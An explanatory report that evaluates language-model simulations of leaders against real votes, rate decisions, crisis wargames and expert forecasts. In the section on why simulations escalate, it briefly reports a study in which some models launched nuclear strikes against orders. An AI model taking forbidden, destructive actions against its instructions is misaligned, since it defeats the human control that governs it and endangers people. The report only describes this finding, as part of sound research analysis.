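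| Response | X | Other presidents | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 20% | 5% | 4.0 |
| Protest note | 80% | 95% | 0.84 |

X stands out from other leaders for using force, and a biographer would be right to dwell on it. But X is still four times as likely to send a protest note as to use force. A simulation that chooses force in 20% of runs reflects what is unusual about X, while one that chooses it in 70% wrongly makes X's distinctive response the most likely one.

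In practice, it is hard to tell a convincing imitation from a caricature when the leader's record is so short. With 2 uses of force in 10 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for X's underlying rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Ten incidents are therefore too few to show whether a simulation that chose force half the time is quite accurate or a gross caricature of X.

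## Simulated legislators and central bankers tested against real votes

Legislators' and central bankers' votes are made public under their names, so researchers can build personas of named officials, predict their votes and check the results. This comes closer to a direct test of simulated leaders than the digital twins of survey respondents did, because the votes are real decisions by people in office.

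### Predicting votes in Congress

Helm and Chen used more than three million posts and reposts on Twitter, now X, by members of the US Congress. To simulate a member, they gave the member's name and an earlier post on a related subject to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta.

The first test was whether the simulations wrote like the members. The model was given the opening 20 characters of 100 real posts by each of 100 members and completed them. A simple program then tried to tell the completions from other real posts by the same member. For 16 of the 100 members, the program was no better at this than at telling apart two sets of the member's real posts.

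Predicting a vote took four more steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote 20 questions about a bill from its public summary, such as whether the member supported its Covid-19 relief measures.
2. For each question, software found the member's most similar post from before the vote, and the model used it to write 20 replies in the member's name.
3. The software converted the replies into lists of numbers and placed all the members on a map, with those who gave similar replies close together.
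4. To predict one member's vote, it looked at how the nearest members on the map had really voted.

The last step requires colleagues' votes on the same bill. In the test, the software was given the votes of nine-tenths of the members and predicted the remaining tenth, repeating this until it had predicted everyone's vote. The method fills gaps in a past roll call, which is easier than forecasting a vote before anyone has cast one.

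Across 13 bills, the median accuracy was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when Helm and Chen built the map from the retrieved posts without generating any replies. They conclude that the model can turn posts with little bearing on a bill into more informative ones. Some of the improvement may come from the members' names, since a model that recognises a name can probably link it to a party. The 0.87 is also slightly too high, because Helm and Chen tried several numbers of neighbours for each bill and reported the best result. They acknowledge this bias, which affects both methods.

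Simply predicting that each member would vote with the majority of their party sometimes worked better than the simulation, as it did for the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, a large Covid-19 relief bill. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, so Republicans could do little to stop it. Helm and Chen suggest that some Republicans may have voted against their own policy preferences to show loyalty, knowing that the bill would pass and that they could still campaign on its benefits. A member's posts may show what they think of a policy but not whether they are making that calculation.

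The simulation did better than the party rule when many members voted against their party. Helm and Chen used this to estimate which senators might do the same on four bills that had already passed the House. A senator got a high flip score if the map placed them close to a House member of the same party who had crossed. Senators with higher scores crossed more often. But senators automatically scored zero if no House member of their party had crossed, so the House vote alone may explain part of the pattern.

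### Personas in the European Parliament

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* simulated how 710 members voted on 47 major proposals in 2024, a total of 27,770 decisions, without using colleagues' votes. Each persona in the best version listed a member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group (an alliance of national parties). To explain the proposal, the prompt included a speech by each group's representative, in random order and with names removed. The researchers chose Llama 3 as one of their models because its stated training cutoff came before the first vote.

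The larger Llama model did best, with a weighted F1 score of 0.793. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted "for" votes that were right, say) with recall (the share of real "for" votes that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the three possible votes, weighting each by how common that vote is. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so always guessing "for" has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.87 for "for" votes and 0 for the others. The weighted score is therefore 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67, even though the guesses are right 77% of the time. Likewise, the simulation's score of 0.793 does not mean that it was right 79% of the time.

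Another simple method came closer, scoring 0.762. The researchers trained a small program to judge whether each group's spokesperson was for or against a proposal, then assigned that position to the whole group. The simulation's 0.03 lead was a modest success, since only the simpler method had information about which group each speaker belonged to.

Most of the improvement from the personas came from party membership. With only a member's name, the smaller Llama model scored 0.681. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding all the other details raised it only to 0.728.

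| European group | Simulation | Always "for" |
|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0.867 | 0.768 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.804 | 0.762 |
| The Left | 0.711 | 0.521 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.529 | 0.135 |

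The high scores for centre-left and liberal members fit the centre-left lean that the researchers found. Without a persona, the larger Llama model supported 43 of the 47 proposals, which put it closest to the Socialists and Renew. But these members were also easy to predict because they supported nearly every proposal. The personas beat the simple rule by the most when predicting far-right members, though the simulation was still least accurate for that group.

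The Llama model almost never predicted an abstention, although 6% of the real votes were abstentions. The researchers suggest that members may abstain when their European group and national party disagree, because the group can advance their careers and the party decides whether they stand again. Since a model has no career at stake, a foreign leader's decision to stall or stay silent may be just as hard to simulate.

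### Changing the debate

About two-thirds of the speeches in the prompts favoured the proposal, which might have pushed the model towards voting "for". To test this, the researchers had Llama rewrite every speech to argue the opposite, using only information from the original. They then reran the simulation, without asking the model to reason before voting. The score fell from 0.772 to 0.753.

Simulated Socialists, liberals and Greens voted much as before, while those at either end of the political spectrum changed their votes far more often. In the smaller Llama model, some far-right personas even switched from "against" to "for" when most of the speeches had turned against the proposals. The researchers think models don't reliably reproduce positions far from their defaults, but acknowledge that the new speeches may also have differed in length and style.

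The same weakness in a simulated adversary could mislead an analyst. If President X's persona holds views far from the model's default, the analyst's description of the blockade may determine the persona's answer. The analyst can check for this by describing the same facts from each side's point of view and comparing the answers.

The simulations also produced convincing arguments for votes they predicted wrongly. On a law to restore damaged ecosystems, a simulated member from the Irish party Sinn Féin voted in favour, arguing that well-managed restoration could benefit farmers, but the real member voted against.

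Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, made the task easier by giving each model the member's speech from the debate before the vote. GPT-4o predicted 84% of votes correctly on a test set with equal numbers "for" and "against". Predicting that members would vote as their group usually did was right 65% of the time. Knowing how most of the group had voted on that proposal raised this to 88%.

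Much of this task is reading comprehension, because a member's speech often reveals how the member will vote. GPT-4o still misread some speeches. It predicted a vote against from a member who complained that a policy's implementation had been slow and disappointing but supported the policy anyway. It also missed the irony in a remark that the European Commission never makes mistakes. When GPT-4o was given only the topic and the member's gender, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as chance. But that prompt omitted the member's name and party, so the result is little evidence of how well GPT-4o can simulate named people.

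### Turning personas into an interest-rate index

Simulations of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, can be tested over time because the committee raises, holds or cuts its main rate at eight scheduled meetings a year. Its hawks favour higher rates to control inflation, and its doves favour lower rates to protect jobs. Hayden Helm, who also worked on the Congress study, and Andrew Dassori simulated the committee in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026).

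Helm and Dassori collected speeches, testimony, press conferences and meeting transcripts by 17 of the committee's 19 members. GPT-4o mini condensed these into 24,333 short statements of position. It then played each member, using an official biography and a few relevant statements from that member's record. The procedure for predicting a decision was:

1. Tell every persona the inflation rate, the unemployment rate and the current interest rate at the time of the meeting.
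2. Ask each one 30 questions, such as whether controlling inflation should come before employment.
3. Score how hawkish the answers are, and average the scores across the committee to get an index.
4. Use earlier meetings to learn which index levels went with rises, holds and cuts, then predict the next decision.

To score the answers, Helm and Dassori wrote five hawkish and five dovish sentences. As in the test for caricature, software converted each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers, then subtracted the dovish average from the hawkish average to get a direction from dovish to hawkish. Each answer's score is found by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in this direction and adding the products.

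In a simplified example with lists of two numbers, if the hawkish average is (0.8, 0.2) and the dovish average is (0.2, 0.6), the direction is the difference between them, (0.6, −0.4). An answer at (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.30. An answer at (0.3, 0.5) scores −0.02, so it is more dovish.

The personas passed some basic checks. A program that saw only an answer correctly picked its author from the 17 personas 48% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The personas' ranking from dovish to hawkish agreed with the members' reputations on about four out of five pairs of members. But a simple average of everything each member had said, with no impersonation, matched the reputations equally well.

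The simulated answers matched these reputations better on questions about a member's priorities than on questions about timing and tactics. For an analyst studying President X, this suggests asking how X weighs trade against sovereignty before asking what X will do next week.

### Comparing the index with simple rules

Helm and Dassori tested the index on the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025.

| Method | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
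|---|---|---|
| Persistence (repeat the last decision) | 25 | 78% |
| Index | 22 | 69% |
| Personas voting directly | 17 | 53% |
| Program using only the economic figures | 16 | 50% |
| Always "hold" | 15 | 47% |

The index clearly beat the base rate, and it also beat a program given only the same kind of economic figures, so the personas' answers added some useful information. But it did worse than repeating the last decision, which was hard to beat because the committee changed course at only seven of the 32 meetings.

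The record of the committee's decisions shows where each method succeeded.

| Type of meeting | Meetings | Index | Persistence | Always "hold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision as last time | 25 | 20 | 25 | 12 |
| Change of course | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **32** | **22** | **25** | **15** |

The index correctly predicted two of the seven changes. Someone who always guessed "hold" would have predicted three, because three of the changes were from raising or cutting to holding. The index looks better on this measure than persistence, which can never predict a change.

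The index missed all six cuts. Persistence got four of them right, because they followed other cuts. On the 26 rises and holds, the index was right 22 times and persistence 21 times, so the index's whole deficit came from cuts. Helm and Dassori explain that members can sound equally hawkish whether they are holding a high rate or beginning to lower it, so a scale from dovish to hawkish cannot separate the two. They propose adding a measure of how urgently members want to ease policy.

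Thirty-two meetings are too few to establish that persistence is better than the index. Only persistence was right at five meetings, and only the index was right at two. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time.

Leakage is a more serious problem, because GPT-4o mini's training data ends in late 2023 and the model may have known about the earlier decisions it was predicting. At the meetings after that date, the index only matched the base rate. The committee held ten times and cut six times in 2024 and 2025, so an index that never predicted a cut could not do better than always guessing "hold". All 11 rises came before the end of 2023, so the later meetings could not test whether the index predicts rises without leakage.

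Helm and Dassori found and removed another leak. The committee publishes its transcripts about five years after each meeting, so a program that files them under the meeting date gives personas access to them before they were public. This mistake raised the index's accuracy from 69% to 75%. Tests of simulated leaders that use declassified papers need the same correction.

The same personas did much worse when Helm and Dassori asked them to vote directly, because they mostly chose to hold. It worked better to score the personas' views and use past meetings to learn how those views related to decisions.

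The index may be better at showing the general direction of policy. It correlated more strongly with interest rates eight meetings later (rank correlation 0.84) than with current rates (0.42). It also tracked later rates better than inflation figures alone did. This evidence comes mostly from one long rise and fall in rates, and knowing that rates will probably be higher next year isn't enough to predict what the committee will do next week.

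### How other simulations of the committee compare

Other simulations of the committee have reported higher accuracy, but their results depend heavily on the inputs and the comparison used. In *MiniFed* (2024), Seok, Wen and colleagues simulated named officials debating and voting at the eight meetings of 2018, and the simulated committee got six decisions right. The real committee alternated between holding interest rates and raising them that year, so predicting the opposite of the previous decision would have been right at all seven meetings after the first, and predicting the same decision again would have been wrong each time.

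The simulated individual votes were less accurate. Among officials who voted more than once, simulated votes matched the real ones between 37.5% and 87.5% of the time, depending on the official. The real officials all voted the same way at each meeting, so any simulated disagreement counted as an error. The real officials may have disagreed in discussion and then supported the consensus, in which case their votes are a poor measure of how well the personas captured their individual views.

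Seok and colleagues also found signs of leakage. Before the test, their model correctly described what car dealers around Cleveland had reported about demand in late summer 2018. They told it to forget what it knew about that meeting, and its next answer was mostly wrong. But such an instruction changes what a model writes without erasing what it learned in training. Their sample persona for Jerome Powell, then the committee's chair, included the view that rates should stay unchanged in May 2018, which is how he voted.

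*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) predicted the direction of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision at all 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024, and the exact size of the move at 15. Predicting that each decision would go in the same direction as the last would have been right at 12. The simulation used three types of committee member instead of named people, so the result does not depend on imitating individuals. It also received market-implied odds for each decision, which can be very accurate by themselves. In a study described by Fortune (2026), the prediction market Kalshi made no errors about the committee's decisions and professional forecasters made one. *FedSight AI* does not report how well the market odds alone would have done.

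*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) used a much harder set of 60 meetings, at which the decision differed from both the one before and the one after. Predicting a repeat of the previous decision would therefore have been wrong every time. The paper's simulated debate among seven members, who were hawks, doves or neutral, was right 31 times, while always guessing "hold" would have been right 30 times. The simulation correctly predicted 7 of 15 rises and 4 of 15 cuts, which always guessing "hold" would have missed. It never predicted a rise when the committee cut, or a cut when the committee raised.

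### What carries over to a foreign leader

The methods that worked best relied on information that is often missing for a foreign leader. Helm and Chen's method needed the votes of a member's colleagues on the same bill, while President X may decide alone. In the European Parliament, national party was one of the most useful details in the persona, but a president who leads the governing party may set its position instead of following it.

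Legislators and central bankers also choose from a short list on a known date. X, by contrast, can respond to the blockade with an escort, talks, a cyberattack or something no analyst has listed, and can do so tomorrow or in six months. This makes it hard even to define a correct prediction. Suppose X uses force in two weeks over ten years. Someone who predicts every week that X will not use force will be right in 518 weeks out of 520 but miss both attacks. A useful test would have to score timing and count false alarms as well as successes.

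Legislators and central bankers also often signal their decisions in advance, while a leader planning a surprise attack has good reason to hide it. Outsiders may not learn for years who ordered a covert attack, or whether a leader considered one and rejected it, and until they do, nobody can score the prediction.

An index like Helm and Dassori's would also be hard to build for X. They could compare the committee's views with dozens of earlier meetings, but X has only ten naval incidents, and a program could find a rule that fits all ten yet is no help in predicting the next one.

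When Helm and Dassori used only the chair's persona, the index was still right at 69% of meetings. Its accuracy therefore did not depend on averaging many people, which is more encouraging for simulating a leader who decides alone. But another member's persona might have done equally well, because all the personas received the same economic figures. Helm and Dassori did not report that comparison, so their results do not show whether the chair's own views mattered.

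Routine decisions could allow a fairer test of a simulated leader. If a leader set a fuel export quota every month, an analyst could record 36 predictions in three years and check whether they were more accurate than assuming each quota would match the previous month's. Success would show that the simulation had captured something about the leader's energy policy, but the analyst would still need separate evidence that it could predict whether the leader would fight over a port.

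## Simulated adversaries in crisis games

Crisis games test a model on decisions that routine votes don't cover, such as whether to fire on another country's ships. The crises are usually invented, so researchers can't compare the model's moves with a real leader's decisions. Instead, they compare them with experts' expectations, human players' choices or other models' moves.

These comparisons can show whether a simulation's decisions depend on the leader being simulated or on the underlying model, but not how well they predict the real leader's decisions. Suppose an analyst runs the blockade scenario with two personas, President X and a more cautious predecessor, on models from two companies. The table shows how often the simulated president opens fire, as a share of runs, using invented numbers.

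| Persona | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| President X | 60% | 20% |
| X's cautious predecessor | 55% | 15% |

Switching the simulated president changes the result by 5 percentage points, while switching the model changes it by 40, so this analyst has learned much more about the two models than about the two presidents.

### A simulated Russia in the Arctic

In November 2025, NSI ran a crisis game in which fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against a Russia run by ChatGPT 4.0, from a generation of models that OpenAI had already replaced. A Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. The game lasted five turns. The NATO players tried to agree on a response by majority, while the AI made one decision for Russia each turn, which could combine several actions. A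 gamemaster checked the AI's decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

NSI's prompt gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, with the largest for Putin's regime and smaller ones for others, including the defence and foreign ministries and two intelligence services. Some weights changed during the game. For example, the defence ministry's rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. The prompt also penalised escalation, using the average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. An average can understate a severe risk. On an illustrative scale from 0 to 1, a move with risks of 0.9, 0 and 0 would have a penalty of 0.3, less than a move with a risk of 0.4 on all three.

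The AI kept up coherent pressure without starting a war, an approach strategists call grey-zone conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that portrayed the boarding as aggression, and began deniable underwater operations.

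Four outside experts on Russia reviewed the game, and the attachés gave their own assessments. Reviewers found the AI's preference for ambiguity and deniability realistic, but thought the AI was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, sent a personal message to another head of state or responded disproportionately. One expert compared Russia's real approach to a repeated game of chicken, an approach largely absent from the simulation. The simulated state also worked too smoothly, with none of the supply problems, corruption or distorted reporting that hamper real Russian operations. The AI also invented a legal basis for its safety zone and offered Poland favourable terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland.

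NSI suggests that the simulated Russia was cautious because the prompt penalised escalation and because language models tend towards measured, consensus answers. It did not report a game without the penalty, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Some participants also felt that the pressure increased in small steps whatever NATO did. The simulated Russia may therefore have made moves that were too small and timed them with too little regard for NATO's actions.

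The game only partly tests whether a model can simulate a leader, because the prompt described Russia's institutions and not Putin's personal style. NSI recommends adding a profile of the leader's tolerance for risk, personal triggers and thresholds for disproportionate action. That would probably make the AI act more like the Putin the experts described. But if experts wrote the profile, their approval of the result would mostly show that the model had followed the profile.

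### Security experts and models in the same crisis

NSI had no human red team to compare with the AI. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had people and models play the same game separately. The 107 human players had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the armed forces or government. They formed 21 teams and acted as advisers to the US president during a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many Chinese militia vessels.

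In the first move, the teams recommended when the crew could fire and how to use a new AI-controlled weapon. By the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned what to do next. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the same briefings. For each game, one model wrote a discussion among six invented advisers and then chose the team's actions.

The two moves offered 21 actions. For 13 of them, the difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action was not statistically significant. For GPT-4, this was true of 8 actions. With only 21 human teams, a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance, so these counts may overstate the agreement. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second.

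GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels in a larger share of its games than GPT-4 did, by 23 percentage points. Some briefings included the president's three priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding these raised GPT-3.5's share by 17 points. GPT-4 became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire, but no more likely to shoot.

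Lamparth and colleagues also tested extreme personas by describing all the advisers on a team as strict pacifists in one version and as aggressive sociopaths in another. Neither model's choices changed significantly in either move. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, a pattern the paper calls "farcical harmony", even when the prompt required them to debate.

The hawk and dove personas in Hogan and Brennen's experiment with Snow Globe seemed to matter far more than the "pacifist" and "sociopath" personas Lamparth and colleagues used. The hawk and dove personas told each leader what to do about war, while "pacifist" and "sociopath" only describe a character. Snow Globe also prompted each leader separately, whereas Lamparth and colleagues had one model write all six parts. A persona may affect decisions mainly when it contains an instruction. If so, calling President X a proud former naval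 officer will change the style of the answers more than whether he chooses talks or missiles.

Longer simulated discussions made the models' choices more aggressive, and so closer to the experts' on this measure, but also led the models to choose more actions than the experts did. The measure is crude because it counts gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive, the same as an invasion.

The two models date from 2023. Newer models write better dialogue and may make more use of a character's background, so the result for pacifists and sociopaths needs repeating before anyone applies it to current models.

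### Newer models and student players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* compared six newer models with students on MBA programmes in the United States. The students had played four training simulations, on the Arctic, the Middle East, tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan, and an American wildfire. Each group represented a government or another organisation and chose its actions from menus. Each model chose from the same menus, but in the role of an analyst deciding for every party. The table gives the share of decisions on which each model agreed with the students.

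| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' between 17% and 33% of the time. The four best models clearly beat that in the first round, but none did in the second.

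The study's design may explain part of the decline. The students made their second-round choices after discussing the results of the first round, while the published prompt requires the model to give both rounds in a single answer. So the models may have been planning for a different situation from the one the students faced. The paper also does not report how often two groups of students would agree with each other, so 54% agreement could be close to the best possible or well short of it.

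The models' actions became more severe from the first round to the second, as the students' did, but the models' explanations stayed conciliatory. Stability and de-escalation were the main theme in 34% to 38% of cases, and models rarely justified a choice by saying they had to defeat or outmatch a rival. The instruction to write as a think-tank analyst may account for some of this. Someone using a simulated President X should check its choices as well as its explanations, because the explanations may sound milder than the actions.

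### Two leaders in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play leaders and gave them far more time to act. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against one another and against copies of themselves. In each game, two fictional nuclear powers fought over territory or some other prize.

The leaders resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. President Alpha, who is young, intellectual and cautious, wants to avoid war and fears looking weak. Premier Beta rose from humble origins, takes greater risks and is known for unpredictable, dramatic gestures. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move and announced an intention. It then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

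Every model played both leaders and, according to Payne, kept its own way of playing whichever side it was on. Games from a scenario about holding an alliance together, which all used the same leader profiles and crisis, show how much the choice of model could matter.

| Models playing the two leaders | Highest step reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to destroy major cities | 16 turns |
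| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration | 40 turns |

These are single games, and Payne does not report the average effect of switching leaders. The profiles did influence what some models wrote. Claude and Gemini, playing Beta, both described their reputation for unpredictability as an advantage. GPT-5.2 also played Beta, but Payne found this reasoning in 0% of its turns. In another game, Claude played the cautious President Alpha. On the last turn, it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, then threatened to destroy the opponent's cities. Alpha's profile did mention a fear of looking weak, so the threat was not entirely out of character. Invented leaders have no real decisions to compare with the model's, unlike Kennedy in replays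 of the Cuban missile crisis.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached threats against cities or worse. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and a random "accident", built into the game to represent errors and miscommunication, raised that to all-out war.

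The scoring encouraged this behaviour. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap in points, and a large enough lead won the game. For example, a side that moved nuclear weapons forward (175 points on Payne's scale) gained ground against one that chose a major conventional assault (80). Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne hid the point values from the models, but they could see how much territory they were winning or losing, and restraint usually lost them territory. The lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence about how a model would simulate a leader who could gain by compromising.

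GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario set a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 1 of the 6 games without a deadline and lost all 4 of those it played against other models. In the 8 games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 6. But the deadline scenarios also described greater dangers. In one, survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another, all options had to be considered. Payne acknowledges that the deadline's effect cannot be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario.

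GPT-5.2's opponents often failed to predict the change. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened, and so predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead launched a nuclear campaign. Gemini's forecast assumed that GPT-5.2's restraint would continue, but on that turn restraint meant certain defeat. A simulation built from President X's ten past incidents could make the same mistake if the eleventh threatens X's hold on power.

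### Changing the country

Other researchers keep the scenario fixed and change only the country. Each scenario in the CSIS benchmark had blanks for "Actor A" and "Actor B", which the researchers filled with different states (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*). They tested seven models from 2024.

When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for Russia, China or India. The results were much the same when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared, so differences in the scenarios do not explain the gap.

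Models also differed in how often they recommended force overall. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the least likely to recommend escalation, and Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B were among the most likely. When given three options, Llama 3.1 8B chose force 26 percentage points more often than a larger model from the same family. Some models chose the extremes less often when they had a middle option, such as a threat. With that option, Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly chose threats, whichever country it was advising.

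When Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues republished the benchmark in May 2026 as *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, they added only DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the same group tested newer models, but on nuclear policy. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 151 scenarios with different countries and wordings. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

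In the crisis scenarios, models could recommend not escalating, or they could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. On average, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The averages for individual models ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Changing the country therefore made a larger difference than changing the model, the opposite of the invented example with President X. Almost all the nuclear recommendations were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers.

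The United States and Britain had the highest rates of force in the earlier benchmark, but the United States had the lowest nuclear rate in the new one. The scenarios and options also changed, so this does not prove that newer models have lost the old bias. In the new ranking, France was close to Russia and China was just below Britain, so the ranking does not divide Western from non-Western countries.

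Some of the differences between countries fit real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But the high figure for North Korea could also be caricature, since the country is famous for nuclear threats. Neither benchmark can distinguish between these explanations, because both use questions about what a state should do. Questions about what it would do might produce a different ranking.

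The benchmarks also name countries rather than leaders. A model may recommend that North Korea make nuclear threats because of its weapons and isolation, and give the same answer whoever is in power.

In the nuclear benchmark, models also often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model's five answers included both nuclear and milder options. Such variation may be realistic, since a real leader might be close to choosing either way. But an analyst who asks only once could get a nuclear threat from a model that would recommend something milder the next time.

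In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in more than 3,600 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Emphasising international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its original level. The United States acquired the island peacefully in 1.9% of games, and only three models reached that outcome. An analyst using only one of the other five might have concluded that a peaceful acquisition was impossible.

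### Why some simulations are too cautious and others too aggressive

The models' age does not explain the difference. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which every model escalated at the start, although peaceful actions were more common overall and nuclear attacks were rare. It also describes a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in twelve later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against orders.

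The games differ in what they encourage and in what the researchers count as normal behaviour.

| Study | Influence of the design | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSI | Penalty for escalation | Experts' view of Russia | Too cautious |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Orders to protect lives and avoid escalation | Security experts acting as American advisers | More escalatory in the first move |
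| *LLMs as Strategic Actors* | Role of a think-tank analyst | Students | Similar rise in severity, with conciliatory explanations |
| Payne | Territory for the side that escalates further | No nuclear use in war since 1945 | Far too aggressive |

Different studies could judge the same move in opposite ways. A warning shot might seem too cautious to an expert who expects Putin to threaten nuclear war, but too aggressive to an American adviser under orders to avoid escalation.

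GPT-5.2 appeared in three of the newer studies. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, its explanations were among the most cooperative. In the nuclear benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers, but in Payne's games with a deadline it used nuclear weapons every time. The benchmark asked for a single recommendation, while Payne's games let a losing position develop over many turns and rewarded escalation. This supports League and Dawson's suspicion that game design causes much of the escalation. Game design cannot be the only cause, though, because different models behaved differently in identical games.

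The designer of a simulation can make a simulated President X look restrained or reckless by changing the penalties and deadlines in the prompt, even if the description of X stays the same. For example, X might send an escort when the prompt penalises escalation and fire missiles when it sets a deadline. Each result depends on the conditions in the prompt, so to choose between them an analyst needs evidence of what the real X stands to lose and how soon, which the model cannot supply.

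## Simulation compared with expert and machine forecasts

A simulated leader is worth building as a forecasting tool only if it predicts decisions better than the alternatives, including human experts and the same language model without a persona.

### Experts and role players

Experts have a poor record of forecasting politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they barely beat chance and were less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory to everything. Tetlock later helped to run tournaments that identified "superforecasters", people who consistently predicted political events exceptionally well.

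Tetlock's experts forecast many kinds of events. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, studied how to predict what the parties to a conflict will decide, which is closer to a simulated leader's task. Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) used eight real disputes with the names disguised. Participants picked the most likely decision from a list, and Green excluded anyone who recognised the dispute. Some were students using their own judgement. Others were experts in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A third group, also students, acted out the dispute as the opposing sides, and Green used the decision they reached as the forecast.

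| Dispute | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Students acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American footballers' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
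| Water dispute between Iraq and Syria | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

The game theorists did no better than the students who relied on their own judgement, and the more experienced game theorists did no better than the rest. Acting out the dispute gave the best results in all eight cases. The most common outcome of the role-plays was correct in seven cases, compared with three for the game theorists' most common forecast.

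Only the water dispute was between governments. In 1975 Syria began filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and both countries massed troops on the border. Syria then agreed to release more water. Nine of the ten role-played sessions ended that way, and six of the eight game theorists predicted it. Role-playing therefore had only a small advantage in the case most like a leader's decision, and that advantage could easily be luck.

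Eight disputes are also a small sample, and researchers tend to pick disputes with surprising endings, which would make ordinary judgement look worse than it is. Green found no comparisons of these methods except his own and Armstrong's, so no independent researcher had confirmed the result.

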